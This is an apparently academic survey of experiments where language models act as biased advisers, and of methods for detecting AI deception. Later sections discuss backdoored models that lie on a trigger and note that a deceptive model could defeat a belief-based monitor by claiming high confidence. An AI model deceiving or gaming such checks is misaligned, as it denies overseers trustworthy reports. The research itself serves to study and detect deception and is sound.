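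Even if some witnesses have better memories than others, a contradiction can be weak evidence that a witness's other details are wrong. Suppose half of all witnesses get 90% of details right and the other half 80%, and that 40% of the first group and 60% of the second contradict themselves. A contradiction then raises the chance that a witness belongs to the less accurate group from 50% to 60%, but lowers the expected accuracy of her other details only from 85% to 84%.

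Omissions and additions are weaker grounds for doubt. A witness who leaves out a detail the second time may have forgotten it or not been asked about it. Newly recalled details look suspicious in court, where a lawyer can ask why the witness didn't mention them to the police. In these experiments, new details tended to be somewhat less accurate than repeated ones, but most were right. People often remember more on a second attempt, particularly if the interviewer asks in a different way.

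### Which comparison to make

An analyst's recommendation and forecast are worth comparing because his incentives pull them in opposite directions. Comparing a suspect's statements with each other doesn't help, at least when he can predict the questions, because he wants the same thing from both and can get it by repeating himself. An investigator learns more by comparing his statement with evidence he doesn't know she has or, failing that, with his answers to questions he couldn't prepare for. An honest witness's errors come from memory, so comparing incentives doesn't help. Each detail has to be checked separately, and contradictory details need checking most.

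The first two comparisons also lose value once the sender knows about them. A suspect who hears the evidence first can fit his story to it, as liars did in Hartwig's experiment. An analyst who knows that investors compare his statements could raise his forecasts to match his recommendations, but the company's managers would then find the forecasts harder to beat, and he would lose some of what he gained by distorting his statements. His inconsistency is therefore more likely to persist after investors notice it. A witness who learns that lawyers look for contradictions may stick to her first account and leave out things she has since remembered correctly.

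## Experiments with language models as senders

A researcher can ask a language model (a system such as ChatGPT, which writes text in reply to a prompt) the same question thousands of times and write the sender's payoffs into the prompt. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) did this with the economic adviser's game, using eight models as the adviser.

### Eight models in the adviser's game

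Each prompt contained the state to six decimal places, the model's bias b, both players' payoffs and a request for one short message. Four of the eight models, including GPT-4o, answer directly. The other four, including GPT-5.5, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The bias took five values from 0 to 0.12. The prompt had five versions: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, one that stressed honesty, and two, described below, with hints about the equilibrium. With 200 states for most combinations, this came to 39,569 calls.

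The receiver was a statistical rule fitted to some of a model's messages and the states behind them, then used to estimate the states behind the rest. The table shows how much information reached the receiver under the first three prompts, measured by mutual information. The scale was cut into 20 equal parts and the result was divided by its maximum, so 1 means full revelation and 0 means babbling.

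| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Information fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but the models overcommunicated far more than the small decline suggests. At a bias of 0.12, the equilibrium carries about 0.8 bits and the messages carried about 3.5. (The measured figures leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers.)

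### Reports that equal the state plus the bias

The models mostly reported the state plus the bias, b. With b = 0.12 and a state of 0.50, the typical message was "0.62". At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus b, and at b = 0 they matched the state exactly.

A receiver who knows the rule can subtract the bias to recover the state, as with Kartik's inflated reports. But this game has no penalty for lying, so the pattern isn't an equilibrium. The models couldn't learn this during the experiment because each call was a single message with no feedback.

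The models behaved like the level-1 senders in Cai and Wang's experiment, who expect to be believed and so name the action they want. The resemblance may be superficial, because nobody asked the models to predict the receiver's action, and a model that just adds the two numbers in its prompt would send the same messages.

Telling the models to be honest, rather than to maximise their payoff, had a negligible effect on how much information their reports conveyed. This is a weak test of the honesty prompt, because adding a constant to every report doesn't change the information. But at b = 0.01 the 99.5% figure covers all three prompts, so the models still added the bias when told to be honest.

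Reports must have followed the rule less exactly at larger biases, or the measured information would have stayed near 1. At b = 0.12, the sender's median loss was 0.0163. If the receiver had recovered every state, the loss would have been b², or 0.0144, so the receiver's estimates were typically off by about 0.04. This may be partly because reports can't sensibly exceed 1. But even if the models had reported exactly 1 whenever the rule gave a higher number, the measured information would have fallen only to about 0.96, so some reports probably followed a different rule.

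A receiver that didn't know the bias couldn't tell whether a report of 0.62 came from a state of 0.62 with no bias or a state of 0.50 with a bias of 0.12. If it later learned the state, one report would reveal the bias. If it never learned the state, it could estimate the bias by averaging many reports, since states between 0 and 1 average 0.5. Over 200 reports the average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the receiver could easily detect a bias of 0.12 but not one of 0.01.

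### Hinting at the equilibrium

One of the extra prompts told the model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The models that answer directly almost never stated a correct interval. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and the other two in 20% to 64%.

With the hint, the same model might therefore say "between 0.26 and 1" instead of "0.62", even with the same state and bias. An overseer who took the vaguer answer as a sign of a larger bias would be wrong.

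The hint also raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. At b = 0.12, a sender that uses the equilibrium intervals loses 0.0496 on average, compared with 0.0144 if the receiver recovers the state exactly. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can state the equilibrium but don't tend to use it. They add that using it wouldn't have reduced the sender's loss in this setting, so the result doesn't show what the models would do where vagueness does reduce it.

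A second hint tested whether the models had worked out the intervals or were just following the hint. It overstated the true number of intervals by two, giving a number no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored it and stated a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 stated one in at most 2% and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have been producing intervals to fit whatever number it was given. Even a correct answer could come from memory, since the formula is standard and the models have probably seen it in training.

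### How a decoding error reversed the result

The first analysis led to nearly the opposite conclusion about the reasoning models. The receiver's rule took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state. This works for messages like "0.62", but after the hint, a single model might send "Interval 7" in one message, "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and a plain number in a third. The rule converted the first to 7 and the second to 0.51, and treated both as values on the same scale.

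At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the original analysis yielded only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues decoded each format separately, they found six intervals in the same messages and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also searched the text for intervals and checked each one against the theory, a method that avoids the errors a fitted rule could introduce.

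They also found that their original method of counting intervals could never detect more than two, whatever the data. A receiver that relied only on sentence embeddings, which summarise a text's meaning as a list of numbers, couldn't recover the value of "0.62" and made nearly full revelation look like babbling. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco can learn from "swordfish" only if it knows the code, and a measure of information has the same limitation.

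The study is a preprint, and the bias existed only as a number in the prompt. It tested each state once per combination, at a single low temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words), so it can't show how much a model's message would change if a user asked the same thing again.

### Senders that learn from payoffs

Other researchers let the algorithm learn from the payoffs it receives instead of describing payoffs to it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned high rewards. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained a sender and a receiver together in Crawford and Sobel's game. The two converged on strategies close to the equilibrium with the highest expected payoffs before the sender sees the state, so they communicated about as much as equilibrium allows.

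The result changes when only the sender learns this way. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a learning sender with a receiver who always makes the best response to the sender's current strategy. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender learns to communicate even when its messages mean nothing at the start. If their preferences differ, no stable outcome exists. The sender's strategy keeps cycling, but its messages stay highly informative.

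The argument against full revelation suggests that a sender that follows its payoffs will keep adjusting its reports to offset whatever the receiver subtracts for bias. Its messages about the same state can then change from month to month even though its bias hasn't. A receiver who knows the current strategy can still interpret them, but an overseer who compares reports from different months could mistake a change in strategy for a change in the facts.

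### Messages between models in repeated games

Messages can also affect how steadily a model behaves. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some games, each player sent one non-binding sentence before every round. Messages made average cooperation follow a significantly smoother path over the ten rounds in 17 of 24 combinations of model and scenario.

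Lore and Heydari then set the temperature to zero, which removes almost all randomness in word choice. Two of the four models' choices still varied sharply from round to round when they couldn't communicate, so sampling wasn't the main cause. Messages made choices more stable in 11 of the 24 combinations and less stable in two, both in a scenario about social relationships.

The average cooperation rate can stay constant while individual players keep changing their actions, if as many switch to cooperation as switch away from it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) therefore counted how often each player changed its action between rounds, using the same four models in four games. Players changed their action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of 96 comparisons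 and increased it in five. Most of the drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite.

The 63.8% is too high to be random, because a player who chose independently each round would switch at most half the time. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen players changed their action every round. They did so even in a game where one action is always better. The round number predicts their next action almost perfectly, although a count of changes alone would make them look very erratic.

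These players had no private facts to report, and both studies mainly measured actions, not whether the messages were true. The results are evidence that talking can steady a model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether its messages reveal its preferences.

### Asking the same question many times

For factual questions, variation across repeated answers can measure a model's confusion. The difficulty is that a model can give one answer in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring variation in meaning. They draw several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

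H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. If it answers "Intel" six times and "It was Intel" four times, all ten answers have the same meaning, so H is zero. If it answers Intel five times, Fairchild three times and IBM twice, H is about 1.5 bits. Grouping answers by meaning removes variation in wording, such as the choice between "great" and "superb".

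High entropy suggests that the model is making its answers up. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

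A model that wrongly answers "AMD" ten times has an entropy of zero, as does one that answers "Intel" ten times. The wrong answer may have been learned in training, or the prompt may reward the model for promoting AMD. In either case the test misses the error because the answers don't vary, and it misses a consistent lie for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, which are false answers that are also arbitrary.

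In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked the model after each response how likely its answer was to be correct (its belief) and how firmly it could defend that answer (its commitment). When the prompt asked for a false answer, reported belief fell much more than reported commitment. In a separate test, readers compared pairs of deceptive answers and, in 78% of comparisons, said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment.

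Low reported belief was a good sign that an answer was deceptive. In the best results across the models and tests, a randomly chosen deceptive answer had a lower reported belief than a randomly chosen non-deceptive one 99% of the time when the prompt had asked for falsehoods, and 89% of the time when it hadn't. Another language model decided which answers counted as deceptive.

But a reported belief is also cheap talk. It was useful here because the models mostly had no reason to misreport it. Asad and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers, which weakened the test. If an overseer penalised low reported belief, a deceptive model would have a reason to claim high belief, just as a biased salesperson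 has a reason to deny earning a commission.

### When answers to hard and easy questions disagree

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) look for deception when the prompt gives the model no reason to deceive. Their questions list who can contact whom. If Ann can contact Bob and Bob can contact Cara, then Ann can contact Cara. They build a long chain of people, remove one link and ask whether the first person can contact the last, so the correct answer is "No". They then ask an easier question about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same missing link.

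Wu and colleagues count it as deceptive behaviour when the model answers "Yes" to the long question and "No" to the short one. They reason that the short answer shows what the model believes, and the long answer contradicts it. A second score compares accuracy on broken chains with accuracy on complete ones. A model that does much better on complete chains tends to claim connections, which they treat as a sign of a hidden objective. They also ask each question in reverse ("cannot contact") to cancel out any preference for the word "Yes".

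In tests of 16 models, both scores generally rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the first score can't distinguish deliberate deception from a model that finds the long question too hard and guesses, and that the second can't distinguish a lie from a systematic mistake. They argue that high scores on both together are strong evidence of deception.

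That doesn't follow if the model guesses one answer more often than the other. Suppose a model answers short questions correctly 95% of the time, can't follow long chains, and guesses that a connection exists 80% of the time. It will be right about 80% of complete long chains and 20% of broken ones, a ratio of four to one. It will also contradict itself on about 76% of the broken chains (0.80 × 0.95). Both scores are high and stay the same when the question is reversed, even though the model hasn't deceived anyone. Longer chains lead to more guessing, so both scores would also rise together, as Wu and colleagues found.

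Wu and colleagues did change the incentives in one experiment, by having the user tell the model that he strongly suspected a connection existed. Two models then leaned further towards claiming connections, but contradictions between their hard and easy answers hardly increased. They conclude that these contradictions depend mainly on the length of the chain, though that dependence is at least as consistent with guessing as with deception.

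### Why deceptive answers are hard to label

Anyone testing a deception detector needs examples that are known to be deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

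A false statement may instead be a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, whether or not it has any idea what its owner believes. One could test this by seeing whether the dog changes its approach when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, one could vary what a model's listener seems to believe and check whether the model's false statements change accordingly. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice would probably keep giving them whatever Alice seemed to believe.

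The model may also be playing a part. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK, which Asad and colleagues later used as one of their three sets of questions, counts this as dishonest. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, a model told that it wants a higher action may likewise just be acting out the role of a biased adviser.

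Contradictions are also hard to interpret, because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make it say otherwise. It would call itself Gemini in one conversation and Qwen in another, and they think it may be sincere in both. They consider consistent answers to rephrased questions reasonable evidence of what a model believes in a given setting, unless the model is sustaining a lie there. In that case, the overseer has to infer that belief from other settings, where the model's belief may differ.

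### Whether stated preferences survive rewording

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned the model its payoff. This payoff is distinct from a model's stated preferences, which it reports when asked. Stated preferences would be poor evidence of anything if they depended on the wording of the question.

Rewording seems to matter less than changing the deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares models' judgements of countries across deployment contexts and wordings. Changing the context significantly shifted individual decisions in 37% of comparisons, and changing the wording did so in 10%. About 5% would be significant by chance, so the effect of wording on these decisions was small. Wording had a larger effect on a second measure, based on how the models ranked countries, where 34% of the results shifted with wording and 76% with context.

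Rewording a question can also accidentally change its meaning. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to paraphrase an incomplete survey question. When the model wasn't shown the answer options, it misread the question, and none of its five paraphrases could be answered with the original options. When it was shown the options, all five paraphrases preserved the meaning. A model may therefore be consistent even if its answer changes after a careless paraphrase.

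Reordering the options is a cleaner test because every word stays the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. New labels for the options barely affected most models, at least at the study's reference time horizons. But in the worst cases, fewer than 10% of answers stayed the same when the order changed, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. These models nearly always picked the same position on the list, so their answers revealed a preference for a position but almost nothing about whether they preferred short-term or long-term options.

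Even stable answers needn't form a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which models acting as judges made circular comparisons, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. One explanation, given in the paper's title, is that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. A sender with several rankings wouldn't have the single fixed b that the adviser's game assumes.

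### Assigned payoffs, stated preferences and choices

A model's choices can also differ from both its assigned payoff and the preferences it states. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general questions, such as questions about their attitude to risk, with their choices in specific situations. It also paraphrases the general questions, which helps separate the effect of new wording from the effect of a new situation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the way researchers ask can change the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences.

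*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gives models everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, first without naming the values behind each action and then naming them. With one exception, models made the same choice both times more often after alignment training. In two model families, larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. A model that changes its choice may have failed to identify the values at stake, or may prefer to be seen choosing the more respectable value.

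When a language model picks an option in a hypothetical dilemma, it only produces text. It gives up nothing and usually never sees a result. Economists treat choices as better evidence than words because choices can have real consequences, as when a person loses money by turning down a commission in order to give honest advice. The model's choice is therefore closer to another stated preference than to the choices of Chung and Harbaugh's experts, who could earn less by telling the truth.
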